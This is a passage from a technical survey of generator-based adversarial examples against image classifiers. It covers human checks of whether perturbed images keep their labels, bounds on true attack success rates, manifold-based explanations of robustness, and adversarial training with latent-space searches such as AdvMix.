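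SemDiff's finding about smiles has two possible explanations, and the success rate is compatible with both. Dai and colleagues (2025) suspect that men smile less than women in the training photographs, so the classifier learned to treat a serious face as male. Alternatively, the generator may have learned the same correlation, so that removing a smile also makes the rest of the face look more masculine.

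Unintended changes are plainer in LANCE, where changing "woman" to "lifeguard" also made the person look male and muscular, and changing "people" to "athletes" altered their apparent race. Such edits make it hard to tell which change caused a classifier's error. They also reduce coverage, since a generator that turns every lifeguard into a man never tests the classifier on female lifeguards. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) reports the same problem in text-to-image models applied to faces and brain scans, where text prompts alone do not change one attribute consistently. It adds a trained component with a loss that pushes the representations of different attributes apart.

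Separating attributes better inside the generator would help, but a tester can also check a diagnosis without a generator. A few real photographs of schnauzers pulling a sled would show whether the breed causes the classifier's errors.

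## Checking that the image keeps its label

A small limit on pixel changes preserves an image's label with almost no extra work, but an image made by a generator may not keep its intended label. A search for dog images that the classifier labels "cat" may produce a picture of a cat, which the software still records as a success. The success rate therefore measures how often the classifier disagrees with an assumed label, and the tester still has to show that the assumed label is correct.

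### Label, realism and visible editing

People can judge whether a generated image keeps its label, whether it looks real, and whether it looks modified, and these judgments often differ for the same image. The Goldilocks dragonfly surrounded by tiny planets is still a dragonfly, but the scene is obviously not real. A street photograph with a green filter shows a real scene and keeps its label, but it has obviously been edited. A handwritten digit can look natural but no longer match its label.

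The purpose of the test determines which judgement matters. A claim that the classifier made a mistake requires only that the image keep its label. A claim that the mistake could happen in ordinary use also requires that the image look realistic. An attacker who has to get a picture past a human moderator needs it to look unmodified, or at least unremarkable.

Software testers often check a weaker condition, validity, which does not show that an image has kept its label. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, call an image valid if a person can confidently give it some label from the task. They had 220 people judge images from five test generators, two people per image, and dropped images on which the two disagreed. One generator, Sinvad, changes the latent code of a variational autoencoder. When it started from house numbers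 showing a 5, people accepted 90% of its images as house numbers, but only 9% of the accepted images still showed a 5. On MNIST, every image was valid, but 58% kept the label.

### How many successes are real

Let $a$ be the share of images that fool the victim model and $v$ the share that keep their label, both measured on the same images. The share $s$ that do both satisfies

$$\max(0,\;a+v-1)\;\le\;s\;\le\;\min(a,v).$$

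The upper limit holds because every image that both fools the model and keeps its label is counted in both $a$ and $v$. For the lower limit, a share $1-a$ of the images does not fool the model and a share $1-v$ loses its label. Together these make up at most $2-a-v$ of the images, so at least $a+v-1$ must do both.

Suppose a fraction $a=0.95$ of the images fool the model and a fraction $v=0.84$ keep their label. Out of 100 images, 5 do not fool the model and 16 have lost their label. The number that both fool the model and keep their label is 79 if these two groups do not overlap, and 84 if the 5 are among the 16. The true success rate is therefore between 79% and 84%, so the reported 95% is 11 to 16 points too high.

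The lower figure is more likely. When a perturbation turns a picture of a dog into a cat, any decent classifier will label it "cat", and the tester, still expecting "dog", counts this as a successful attack. Images that no longer match their original labels therefore tend to be among the apparent successes, and the images that failed to fool the model mostly still match theirs.

The range is narrow here because $a$ is close to 1. With $a=v=0.6$ it runs from 20% to 60%, which is hardly informative. Testers can avoid this problem by having people label only the images that fooled the victim, as Song and colleagues did with their GAN images. If a share $v_f$ of those images keep their label, then $s=a\,v_f$ exactly. Labels collected on the generator's ordinary outputs can't replace these, because the search may pick out the rare outputs that don't match their intended label.

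Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) made this kind of count in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*. They ran the same evolutionary search over the latent codes of autoencoders, GANs and Stable Diffusion, starting from images that the classifier labelled correctly. Two of the 364 human participants judged each image that fooled the classifier. The table gives the results for Stable Diffusion with the larger of two search steps.

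| Task | Fooled the classifier | Also valid | Also kept the label |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST digits | 87 | 35 | 12 |
| SVHN house numbers | 95 | 22 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 87 | 54 | 37 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 87 | 82 | 46 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 73 | 73 | 63 |

The search fooled the classifier from every starting image, so the attack success rate is 100% in each row. The share of confirmed errors ranges from 4% for house numbers to 86% for pizzas. The house-number figure is probably too low, since the images are tiny and those on which the two people disagreed don't count as valid. Invalid images can't explain the teddy-bear figure, since 82 of 87 images were valid but only 46 still showed a teddy bear. With BigGAN, only 23 of 85 teddy-bear images kept the label.

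The search encouraged this drift because it doubled its step whenever it stopped making progress, and nothing in its objective favoured the original class. Maryam and colleagues also lowered Stable Diffusion's guidance scale from 3.5 for the starting images to 1.4 during the search, which weakened the influence of the prompt. Their results are better evidence of the risk of drift in unconstrained searches than in attacks that take a few small steps.

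### Two studies that asked for the label

Poursaeed and colleagues report the highest agreement. They tested 4,800 StyleGAN images of cars, cats and ten kinds of scene, half with changed styles and half with changed noise. Three workers chose a label for each image from a list. The majority vote matched the expected label for 99.2% of the images (98.7% for style changes and 99.7% for noise changes).

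The conditions made it easier for images to keep their labels. The attack took only a few steps, and its untargeted version aimed at the least likely class, which an image would have to change a lot to reach. The generator probably helped too, since a StyleGAN trained only on bedrooms can hardly produce a church. The study left out the faces, where the attack had sometimes altered masculine and feminine features, so the 99.2% doesn't cover the task in which small edits could most easily change the correct label.

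In a separate test, workers judged whether images were real or generated. They called 74.7% of the unaltered StyleGAN images real, 74.3% of those with changed noise and 70.8% of those with changed styles. The attack therefore made the images look only slightly less real than unaltered StyleGAN images. The paper doesn't report how often workers called real photographs real in this test, so we can't tell how much realism was lost by using the generator in the first place.

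Kollovieh and colleagues tested ScoreAG with 60 people and 200 CIFAR-10 images, 50 of each type below. They chose CIFAR-10 because larger datasets contain many classes that only experts can tell apart. They showed the adversarial images before the unaltered ones so that people would not have a clean version to remember. People could also answer "Other / I don't know".

| Images | Classifier correct | Majority of people correct |
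|---|---:|---:|
| Real, unaltered | 98% | 100% |
| Real, modified by the attack | 2% | 94% |
| Synthetic, no attack | 94% | 94% |
| Synthetic, adversarial | 0% | 70% |

Of the 50 modified photographs, 46 or 47 are real successes, because the classifier was right about one and people disagreed with the assigned label for three. The count for the synthetic images is exact, because the team kept only images that had already fooled the classifier, and 35 of those 50 were real errors.

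The unattacked synthetic images provide a baseline that most studies lack. People rejected the requested label for 6% of them and for 30% of the attacked images, so the generator alone cannot account for the higher rate. The increase came from steering the generator and then keeping only the images to which the classifier gave a different label.

Sixty votes make each image's label quite reliable, but 50 images of each type is a small sample. The 95% confidence intervals are about 83% to 99% for the modified photographs and 55% to 82% for the adversarial synthetic images. The modified photographs may also have been easier than usual, since their average $\ell_2$ distance from the originals was 0.68, while the median in the larger experiment with the same settings was 1.12.

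### SCOOTER and visible changes

Many papers on unrestricted attacks claim that people cannot see the changes. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, built a procedure for testing that claim. Their definition starts from an image $x$ with exactly one correct label, which the model gets right. A changed image $x'$ is an unrestricted adversarial example if people still give it that label, the model does not, and

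$$\big|\mathbb{E}[R(x')]-\mathbb{E}[R(x)]\big|\le\Delta,$$

where $R$ is a person's rating of how modified the image looks. Requiring one correct label rules out a cheap trick, in which the attacker gets the model to name a second object that is also in the picture. The definition leaves out images made from scratch, since these have no original.

Participants first had to pass a colour-blindness test and pick out the modified image in at least five of six practice pairs. Each then rated 50 real photographs and 50 adversarial images from "definitely modified" ($-2$) to "definitely real" ($+2$). Six further images were used as attention checks.

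A standard statistical test looks for a difference between two groups, and a small study may miss one simply because it is small. Fazlija and colleagues therefore used an equivalence test, which starts by assuming that the two average ratings differ by more than 0.2. An attack passes only if the data rule out a difference that large in either direction. The margin of 0.2 came from simulations that repeatedly drew groups of participants from the first three experiments and measured how much the average rating of real photographs varied.

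In total, 346 people rated six attacks on an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Natural Color Fool recolours each region of a photograph with colours typical of that kind of region. AdvPP is the attack from *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective*.

| Attack | Attack success rate | Adversarial images | Real images | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hosseini and Poovendran's colour shift | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
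| Bhattad and colleagues' recolouring | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

All six attacks failed, and even the smallest gap among them, AdvPP's, was more than five times the margin. A seventh attack, related to the winner of the 2021 ImageNet competition, had a gap of 1.01 and fooled the model only 3.6% of the time. Images from the colour shift, the oldest and simplest method, looked less modified than DiffAttack's.

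Bhattad and colleagues' workers could barely tell recoloured images from the originals, but they had only three seconds for each pair. The SCOOTER participants averaged almost seven seconds per image, had just practised spotting edits, and knew that some images were altered. The robust victim model probably also mattered, because fooling it may take stronger colours. The results refute the claim that an attentive viewer can't see the changes, but a casual viewer might still miss some of them.

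The scores also don't establish whether an image kept its label, because nobody asked the participants what the pictures showed. A garish red lizard can score $-2$ even if everyone who sees it recognizes a lizard. Misclassifying that image would count as a real error in a robustness test.

### What a detector lets through

To check the object detector in the Goldilocks procedure, Sivakumar and colleagues generated images without using the detector and showed 699 of them to seven people, about 100 each. The participants said whether each image contained the labelled object, the object the classifier had named, both or neither. Their answers matched the detector's output on whether the labelled object was present in 521 images. The detector rejected 99 images that contained the object and passed 79 that did not.

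The main text describes the resulting score of 84% as recall, the share of images containing the object that pass the detector. The supplement calls it precision, the share of passed images that contain the object. The counts are plausible only if the score is precision. If it were recall, the detector would have correctly passed about 520 images but correctly rejected only one of the 80 without the object. With a precision of 84%, about 415 of the 494 passed images contain the object, and the detector correctly rejected 106 others. About one in six passed images therefore lacks the object.

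By the same counts, about 74% of the unfiltered images contained the object, compared with 84% of those that passed the filter. The filter removed a little over half of the images without the object and about a fifth of those with it.

Selecting the image with the highest surrogate loss in each round could concentrate the remaining mistakes. An image with no dragonfly in it will usually have a high loss for "dragonfly", so it has a good chance of winning. The ImageNet test set contains about six images per source photograph and round. If one in six lacks its object and the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of six does is

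$$1-(5/6)^6\approx0.67.$$

If a missing object always produced the highest loss, two thirds of the selected images would be invalid. The real share must be lower, because difficult pictures of dragonflies can also have a high loss. The human check doesn't measure this share, because it sampled evenly from the generated images rather than from the selected ones.

The size of the test set suggests that it includes all the images that passed. If so, the selection mainly affects which captions are carried into the next round. If SDXL left out the dragonfly because the caption described too many other things, it may well leave it out again when the caption grows longer.

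In the test with four ImageNet classifiers, the error rate was 23% after one round and 76% after three. If 84% of the images contained their object in both rounds, real errors would make up between 7% and 23% of the first-round images and between 60% and 76% of the third-round images. Images without their object could therefore account for most of the first-round errors, but at most about a fifth of the third-round errors. However, the share of images that contain their object probably falls as scenes become more crowded, and the paper does not report it by round.

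### Image-quality scores

FID doesn't use labels, so AdvDiff's good score can't replace a check of what its images show. FID can also be a poor guide to how people see the images. Fazlija and colleagues computed a Fréchet distance the same way as FID, but with features from a newer image network. Of the six attacks, Natural Color Fool made the most obviously modified images but had the best score, 147, while AdvPP made the least obviously modified images and had the worst, 1,865.

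The difference in sample size may explain much of this reversal. The comparison used only successful adversarial images, about 2,700 for Natural Color Fool and 240 for AdvPP. The Fréchet Inception distance (FID) tends to be higher for small samples, so an attack can get a better quality score just by succeeding more often. FID comparisons between attacks need equal numbers of images, preferably from the same classes.

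LPIPS avoids the sample-size problem because it compares each changed image with its original. The SCOOTER team tested it along with 14 other measures of this type, and found that none reliably tracked the human ratings. The most consistent one, TOPIQ, reached a rank correlation of 0.46 for the simple colour shift, but only 0.27 for DiffAttack and 0.10 for AdvPP. (A correlation of 1 would mean that it ordered the images exactly as people did.)

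Some attacks had too few ratings per image for a fair test. DiffAttack's images had only about two each, which would lower the correlation even for a perfect measure. AdvPP's had about ten, so its result is more convincing. All these correlations concern how visible the modification is. For checking labels, a distance from the original image has the same weakness as a pixel norm.

### One model vouching for another

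A model that judges images directly is much cheaper than a panel of people. Fazlija and colleagues gave their rating instructions to GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that accepts images. Rating 2,966 images cost about \$4.90, compared with \$293 for a human study of one attack. GPT-4o rated 96% of the real photographs positively. It rated 89% to 95% of the images from four attacks negatively, but only 61% of ACA's images and 29% of AdvPP's. It failed most often on the attack that people also found hardest, where a tester most needs a reliable judge. Newer models may do better, but someone would have to compare their ratings with people's on the same kind of images.

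Auxiliary classifiers, such as those in Song's GAN search and SemDiff, may have the same weakness as the victim. The same image then fools both, and the tester discards a real error. The tester can also accept an image whose object has changed, because the search follows the auxiliary classifier's gradient and can find images that fool it into keeping the old label. A classifier that played no part in the search would provide better evidence. Even so, a model that always gave the right label would itself be a perfect classifier for the task, much as Tramèr and colleagues argued about a perfect distance.

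Riccio and Tonella tested two automatic validators, each built on an autoencoder trained on the victim's training images. Both reject an image if the autoencoder reconstructs it badly. Across all the tests, the validators agreed with people about validity 78% of the time, but their mistakes were systematic. On ImageNet, both accepted all 20 of Sinvad's images. The two human judges agreed about only ten of these, and rejected four of the ten as showing no real object. The images were incoherent patchworks, but their local textures were familiar enough for the autoencoders to reproduce.

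The validators also made the opposite mistake, rejecting valid images with an unfamiliar style. A generator called DeepJanus redraws house numbers as black-and-white outlines. One validator accepted 1% of these images and the other accepted none, while people accepted 61% of the ones on which they agreed. A tester who used either validator as a filter would lose many of the unusual but readable images on which a classifier is most likely to fail. Neither validator checks the label, and both accepted all of Sinvad's house numbers, although hardly any still showed a 5.

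## Robustness to generated images compared with robustness to pixel noise

If people confirm that a generated image keeps its label, a classifier that gets it wrong has made a real mistake. The mistake may come from the same weakness that pixel noise exploits, or it may be an ordinary test error found by a search. In the second case, more training data could help more than a special defence. Researchers have tried to separate these explanations by studying where adversarial images lie relative to realistic ones.

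### The manifold picture

Setting every pixel at random almost always produces static. According to the manifold hypothesis, realistic images occupy only a manifold, a thin, curved region of pixel space with far fewer dimensions than an image has pixel values. A photographed face can vary in pose, lighting, expression and many other ways, but these variations produce only a tiny part of the possible pixel patterns. Adding independent noise to each pixel nearly always moves an image off the manifold. A generator's outputs also form a thin region, because its latent code is short. If the generator has learned the data well, its outputs lie close to the manifold of real images, so a search over latent codes stays approximately on that manifold.

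In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) compared the images people recognise with those a network accepts by measuring each set's participation ratio, which roughly counts the directions in which the images vary substantially. The ratio was about 10, out of a possible 3,072, for CIFAR-10 photographs of one class, and about 3,060 for images that a standard network put in one class with more than 90% confidence. More robust networks had lower ratios, but even the most robust had a ratio of about 250. Salvatore and colleagues argue that the region a network accepts as "cat" takes up so much of pixel space that every photograph of a dog is close to it.

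Each accepted image was made by adjusting random noise until the network was confident. A fragile network needs only a slight adjustment, so the result is still mostly noise, which varies in nearly every direction. The value of 3,060 may therefore reflect the starting points more than the shape of the region. It still means that almost any noise image is very close to one that a fragile network will confidently classify as a cat.

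### Four findings about the manifold

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested whether adversarial examples leave the data manifold. Nobody knows the exact manifold of real photographs, so they built FONTS, a dataset with a known one. It contains the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. Six numbers describe these changes, and an attack can follow gradients through the program that draws the letters. For handwritten digits (EMNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and CelebA faces, they trained a generator combining a variational autoencoder and a GAN separately for each class.

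They compared a pixel attack with an attack on the latent code $z$ of each test image:

$$\max_{\|\zeta\|_\infty\le\eta}L\big(f(g(z+\zeta)),y\big).$$

By their definition, the result counts as an on-manifold adversarial example only if $y$ is still its most probable label under the true data distribution. The separate generators are meant to ensure this, since a generator trained only on 5s is unlikely to produce a 6.

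Ordinary adversarial examples left the manifold. For each one on FONTS, Stutz and colleagues searched for the closest image on the manifold, and it was almost always the original test image. The attack had therefore moved away from the manifold at nearly a right angle. They explain that a well-trained classifier has a low loss almost everywhere on the manifold, so the loss rises fastest in directions that lead off it. The right angle alone is weak evidence for this explanation, because random noise would also leave at nearly a right angle. These images have 784 pixels, and a random direction would have on average less than 1% of its squared length along any given six dimensions.

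Adversarial examples also exist on the manifold, though they were harder to find. They differ from the originals in ways a person could describe, such as a missing tail on an 8 or a missing collar on a pullover. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) reports a similar contrast on CIFAR-10. Attacks restricted to directions off an approximate manifold made changes that looked like noise, and these were smaller than the changes needed by attacks restricted to the manifold. An on-manifold attack got a plane classified as a bird by colouring it and shortening its wings, and enough such changes could make the picture show an actual bird.

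On-manifold robustness closely followed ordinary test error. Stutz and colleagues trained networks on 250 to 40,000 images, and both the test error and the success rate of the latent attack fell as the training set grew. The relationship was clear on FONTS and EMNIST and weaker on Fashion-MNIST, where they think the generated examples were less like real test errors. The success rate counts only images that the network classified correctly before the attack, so existing test errors alone can't explain this relationship.

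By contrast, the success rate of pixel-noise attacks hardly changed as test error fell, except against adversarially trained networks. Stutz and colleagues conclude that better accuracy need not make a given kind of network less robust to noise. But the attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3, and against some networks it succeeded nearly 100% of the time at every level of test error, which left little room for a trend to show. Their CelebA experiment is more convincing because they also measured the average size of the changes and reached the same conclusion.

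### Training on one kind of attack

If on-manifold adversarial examples are test errors, training on them should improve ordinary accuracy. Stutz and colleagues tested this by using their latent attack to generate examples during adversarial training. This reduced test error considerably on FONTS, especially with little training data, but the gain was smaller on EMNIST and mostly disappeared on Fashion-MNIST. The gain returned when they searched over shifts, rotations and similar transformations instead of using the learned generator, and it was larger than with random transformations. The imperfect generator had therefore probably limited the earlier gains.

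Test error also depended on whether the attack preserved labels. With one generator for all classes, the attack often changed an image's class, even with $\eta$ reduced from 0.3 to 0.1, and training on those images gave slightly higher test error than normal training. Adversarial training on pixels also raised test error, and needed roughly 1.5 to 2 times as much data to match the accuracy of normal training.

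*Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2022) tested each kind of training against both kinds of attack. The table gives accuracy on ordinary images, under PGD on the pixels, and under PGD on the latent code of a class-conditional generator.

| Dataset | Training | Ordinary images | Pixel attack | Latent attack |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
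| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 91.8% | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Pixel attacks | 80.7% | 50.2% | 8.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Latent attacks | 78.9% | 3.2% | 26.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Both | 79.2% | 49.8% | 28.5% |
| ImageNet | Standard | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| ImageNet | Pixel attacks | 73.3% | 38.9% | 7.2% |
| ImageNet | Latent attacks | 78.1% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| ImageNet | Both | 78.0% | 37.9% | 20.5% |

Training against one attack gave little or no protection against the other, but a single network could learn to resist both. This is good evidence that the two attacks exploit largely separate weaknesses. It doesn't show which attack is stronger, because the limits on changes to pixels and to codes have no common scale.

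Latent training raised ordinary accuracy on ImageNet by 3.4 points, as Stutz's account predicts, but lowered it on CIFAR-10 by almost 13 points. Perhaps the CIFAR-10 generator was too poor, or its images too often no longer matched their labels.

Xiao and colleagues also found that noise can be harmful without leaving the manifold. When they restricted a pixel attack on CIFAR-10 to the 500 directions in which images of a class vary most, a standard network's accuracy was 12%, compared with 22% for the 500 directions of least variation. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that classifiers are fragile only off the manifold, although a flat space of 500 dimensions is a crude substitute for a thin, curved manifold.

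### A limit on any classifier

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, asked how robust a classifier could possibly be if a generator produced all the data. Each image is $x=g(z)$, where $z$ contains $d$ numbers from a standard Gaussian. They define two distances:

$$r_{\text{in}}(x)=\min_r\|g(z+r)-x\|\;\text{ such that }\;f(g(z+r))\ne f(x),$$

$$r_{\text{unc}}(x)=\min_r\|r\|\;\text{ such that }\;f(x+r)\ne f(x).$$

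The in-distribution robustness $r_{\text{in}}$ is the distance to the nearest generated image that gets a different answer. The unconstrained robustness $r_{\text{unc}}$ is the distance to the nearest such image of any kind, generated or not, so it can never be larger than $r_{\text{in}}$.

The theorem assumes a smooth generator. In the simplest case, moving the code by a distance $t$ moves the image by at most $Lt$, for some constant $L$. If the classifier gives no single answer to more than half of the images, then

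$$\mathbb{P}\big(r_{\text{in}}(x)\le\eta\big)\ge1-\sqrt{\pi/2}\;e^{-(\eta/L)^2/2}.$$

At $\eta=2L$ the right-hand side is 0.83, so at least 83% of images lie within $2L$ of an image that the classifier labels differently. Suppose that images have the same typical length as codes, about $\sqrt d$, and that $L=1$. A change of $2L$ is then a fifth of an image's length when $d=100$, but only a fiftieth when $d=10{,}000$.

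The proof uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Let $\Phi$ be the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian, and let $A$ be a set of codes with probability $\Phi(a)$. The inequality guarantees that the codes within a distance $t$ of $A$ have probability at least $\Phi(a+t)$. No set with the same probability grows more slowly than one with a flat boundary.

If a classifier divides the codes into two equally likely classes, "cat" and "dog", each class has probability $\Phi(0)=0.5$. The codes within distance 1 of a cat code have probability at least $\Phi(1)=0.84$. This includes the cat codes themselves, so the dog codes within 1 of a cat code have probability at least 0.34. The same is true of cat codes near a dog code, so at least 68% of all codes are within 1 of a code that the classifier labels differently. At least 95% are within 2. A code with 100 numbers has a typical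 length of about 10, so nearly every code is fairly close to the boundary, wherever the classifier puts it.

### Why the limit does not make every classifier fragile

The theorem covers every change in a classifier's answer, including correct ones. As an image changes from a 3 to an 8, even a perfect classifier, or a person, has to switch answers at some point. Fawzi and colleagues therefore also read their result as a constraint on generators. If people resist all small changes, no generator that is both very smooth and very high-dimensional can describe natural images. A class-conditional generator need not be smooth across classes, because its output can jump when the label changes. The theorem limits only the size of a change, not how visible it is.

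Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, define measures that leave out correct changes of answer. They call an attack consistent if it changes the model's answer but not the true score that determines the label. For a linear model with weights $\hat w$, a consistent attack of $\ell_2$ size $\varepsilon$ exists when

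$$\varepsilon\,\|\hat w_\perp\|_2\ge|\hat w^\top x|,$$

where $\hat w_\perp$ is the part of $\hat w$ at right angles to the true weights.

For example, suppose that the true label depends only on $x_1$, but the model has learned the weights $(3,1)$. If an input has a score of 2 and $\varepsilon=1$, an unrestricted attack can lower the score by $\sqrt{10}\approx3.2$ and change the model's answer. A consistent attack fails because it can change only $x_2$, which lowers the score by at most 1. If the model had learned the correct direction, $\hat w_\perp$ would be zero and no consistent attack could succeed, even for an input right beside the boundary. The strictest measure that Vilucchio and colleagues propose also excludes inputs that the model misclassified before the change. Applying these measures to photographs would require the true score, which is available only in artificial problems.

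Fawzi and colleagues also compared their limit with the robustness of real networks on images from a CIFAR-10 generator with $d=100$. The table gives the distance within which the answer changes for a quarter of the images, as a percentage of the typical image length.

| Classifier | Test error | In-distribution | Unconstrained |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Upper limit for any classifier | – | 10% | 10% |
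| VGG | 5.5% | 0.48% | 0.023% |
| Wide ResNet | 3.9% | 0.59% | 0.020% |
| Wide ResNet, adversarially trained | 16.0% | 0.83% | 0.20% |

Even the most robust network's robustness is 12 times below the theorem's limit for generated images and 50 times below it for arbitrary ones. The theorem therefore allows much more robust classifiers, and most of these networks' fragility must have another cause. Adversarial training increased the unconstrained distance tenfold but the in-distribution distance by only about 40%, which fits the other evidence that training on pixel perturbations mainly improves robustness to pixel perturbations.

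In principle, in-distribution robustness could provide unconstrained robustness. Fawzi and colleagues construct a classifier that replaces any input with the nearest generated image and labels that image. Suppose an attacker moves a generated image $x$ by a distance $r$. The generated image nearest to the altered input is at most $r$ from it, because $x$ is itself a generated image at distance $r$. That nearest image is therefore at most $2r$ from $x$, so the new classifier's unconstrained robustness is at least half of its in-distribution robustness. This guarantee requires finding the exact nearest generated image, which is rarely possible with a real generator.

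### How a search reaches rare errors

Song and colleagues give a linear argument that small changes to many latent numbers can add up to an error, even if the generator is perfect. If each of $m$ numbers changes by $\epsilon$, the score can change in proportion to $\epsilon m$, while the latent code moves a distance of only $\epsilon\sqrt m$. With 100 numbers and steps of 0.1, that distance is 1, a tenth of the code's typical length. The argument does not establish how often such errors occur, which depends on how steeply the score changes with each number and on the classifier's initial confidence.

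Applying the isoperimetric inequality to the set of errors gives a more definite answer without assuming linearity. Suppose a classifier is wrong about 1% of the Gaussian codes for some class. Since $\Phi(-2.33)=0.01$, at least half of all codes lie within 2.33 of an error, and at least 95% lie within 4. A classifier can therefore be 99% accurate on the generator's ordinary outputs even though a thorough search from nearly every starting point would find an error.

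This helps explain why on-manifold robustness improves as test error falls, but it also means Stutz and colleagues go too far in calling the two essentially the same. Test error measures how common errors are, but an attack can succeed with a single error nearby. Reducing the error rate from 1% to 0.1% raises the upper limit on the median distance to the nearest error only from 2.33 to 3.09. To keep 95% of codes more than 2 away from any error, the error rate would have to be below about 1 in 7,500.

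### Security threat or test error?

Song and colleagues treat any input that fools a classifier but not people as a potential security threat. Gilmer and colleagues define an adversarial example by who supplies it, not by any property of the image, so the same image can be both an ordinary test error and an attack. They point out that detectors already miss some real stop signs, and that an attacker could simply knock a sign over. Generated images are therefore a practical threat only if an attacker can deliver them and has no easier option.

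If the search is what makes the attack dangerous, it should find far more errors than sampling random codes from the same region, and it should keep finding them after the defender retrains. Gilmer and colleagues note that an attack that ignores the defender's model produces a fixed distribution of inputs, which the defender can collect and train on. An attack that adapts to each new model gives the defender no fixed distribution to collect. Dunn's results fit this distinction, since repeated training taught the classifier to resist searches of a fixed GAN but not GANs retrained against it.

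Stutz and colleagues argue that on-manifold adversarial examples are just test errors. If so, more ordinary data should make them rarer, and training on them should improve accuracy on real images. The FONTS results support both predictions, while Xiao's results are mixed. *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* (2025) provides further support. It trained a detector of AI-made images on adversarial images produced by changing a diffusion model's starting noise. The detector's average accuracy across the test sets rose to 94.63%, a substantially larger gain than from training on pixel attacks. This case is unusually favourable because the detector's task is to recognise generated images.

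The search view and the test-error view are compatible, because a search can find real test errors faster than random sampling. They differ mostly on the remedy. The isoperimetric calculation supports defences designed to counter the search, because ordinary gains in accuracy increase the distance to the nearest error only slowly.

A third explanation, which competes more directly with the other two, is covariate shift, where test inputs come from a different distribution than the training data. Song and colleagues attribute adversarial examples in general to it. Generated images may contain subtle artefacts that real images lack, and these might cause a classifier to fail. If so, the classifier should also do badly on the generator's ordinary outputs, and other classifiers trained on the same real data should often fail on the same adversarial images.

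Song's transfer experiment is evidence against this as the main cause, at least on MNIST. Two networks with a different architecture classified 92.7% and 93.7% of the adversarial digits correctly, so most of the errors were specific to the network under attack. The other networks still made about ten times as many errors as on ordinary digits, which means the images were also somewhat harder in general. Fawzi and colleagues prove that two accurate classifiers must share some adversarial perturbations, but a search that uses only one classifier's gradients won't necessarily find the shared ones.

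Testing a classifier on unedited synthetic images can rule out a general problem with the generator, as it did for SDXL in the Goldilocks study, but not artefacts that appear only at the unusual codes a search reaches. To check for those, the tester needs to compare the adversarial codes with random codes at the same distance from the starting point, with people checking the labels of both groups. If the classifier fails equally often on the random codes, the distance explains the errors. If it fails much less often on them, the search has found weaknesses that random sampling would mostly miss.

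## Training and purifying against generated perturbations

If a latent search finds errors that random sampling would mostly miss, a developer can add the misclassified images to the training data. Another defence, purification, leaves the classifier unchanged and first passes each incoming image through a generative model to try to remove whatever an attacker added.

### The training problem

Adversarial training on a generated perturbation set keeps the usual min-max form and changes only the set. If the classifier has weights $\theta$, the problem is

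$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|z\|\le\varepsilon}L\big(f_\theta(g(z,x)),y\big)\Big].$$

For each training image, the inner search runs a few steps of PGD on the latent code $z$, and the outer step updates $\theta$ on the worst image found. The generator's weights stay fixed. Drawing $z$ at random instead gives ordinary data augmentation, which takes much less computation, so a fair experiment compares the two methods.

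Every image from the inner search enters training with the label $y$, even if the image no longer matches it. Mislabeled images inflate the error count when used for testing and teach the classifier wrong labels when used for training. Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training*, trained classifiers on images from Song's GAN search. Accuracy on ordinary images fell from 99.5% to 98.2% on MNIST, from 97.8% to 96.4% on SVHN and from 98.0% to 96.9% on CelebA. They attribute the drop to poor image quality. Wrong labels are another likely cause, since people had accepted the requested label for only about 84% to 91% of the images from that search.

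### Searching only what should not matter

Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations*, try to avoid wrong labels by restricting which part of the code the search may change. Their method, AdvMix, splits the code into $z_\parallel$, which may affect the label, and $z_\perp$, which should not:

$$P(y\mid z_\parallel,z_\perp)=P(y\mid z_\parallel).$$

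Training then minimises the average of

$$\max_{\tilde z_\perp}L\big(f_\theta(g(z_\parallel,\tilde z_\perp)),y\big).$$

If the split is right, the search needs no small radius to protect the label, because any typical value of $\tilde z_\perp$ will do.

AdvMix uses StyleGAN's layers to approximately separate what a classifier should ignore, $z_\perp$, from what it should use, $z_\parallel$. It assigns the late layers' fine styles, which mostly control colour, to $z_\perp$ and the earlier layers' coarse styles to $z_\parallel$. This split suits a smile detector, which should ignore skin tone and make-up, but it would be wrong for a hair colour classifier, so someone has to choose the split for each task.

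The procedure has four steps:

1. Before training, an optimiser finds StyleGAN styles that reproduce each training photograph. Several codes can produce the same image, and some of them mix badly with other styles. An extra loss term therefore also keeps the photograph recognisable when random fine styles replace its own.
2. During training, the method keeps the photograph's coarse styles and draws random fine styles.
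3. Gradient steps adjust the fine styles to raise the classifier's loss, moving each number by at most 0.03 from where it started.
4. If the classifier still gives the right answer, the search starts again with new fine styles, up to five starts in all. The classifier trains on the worst image found.

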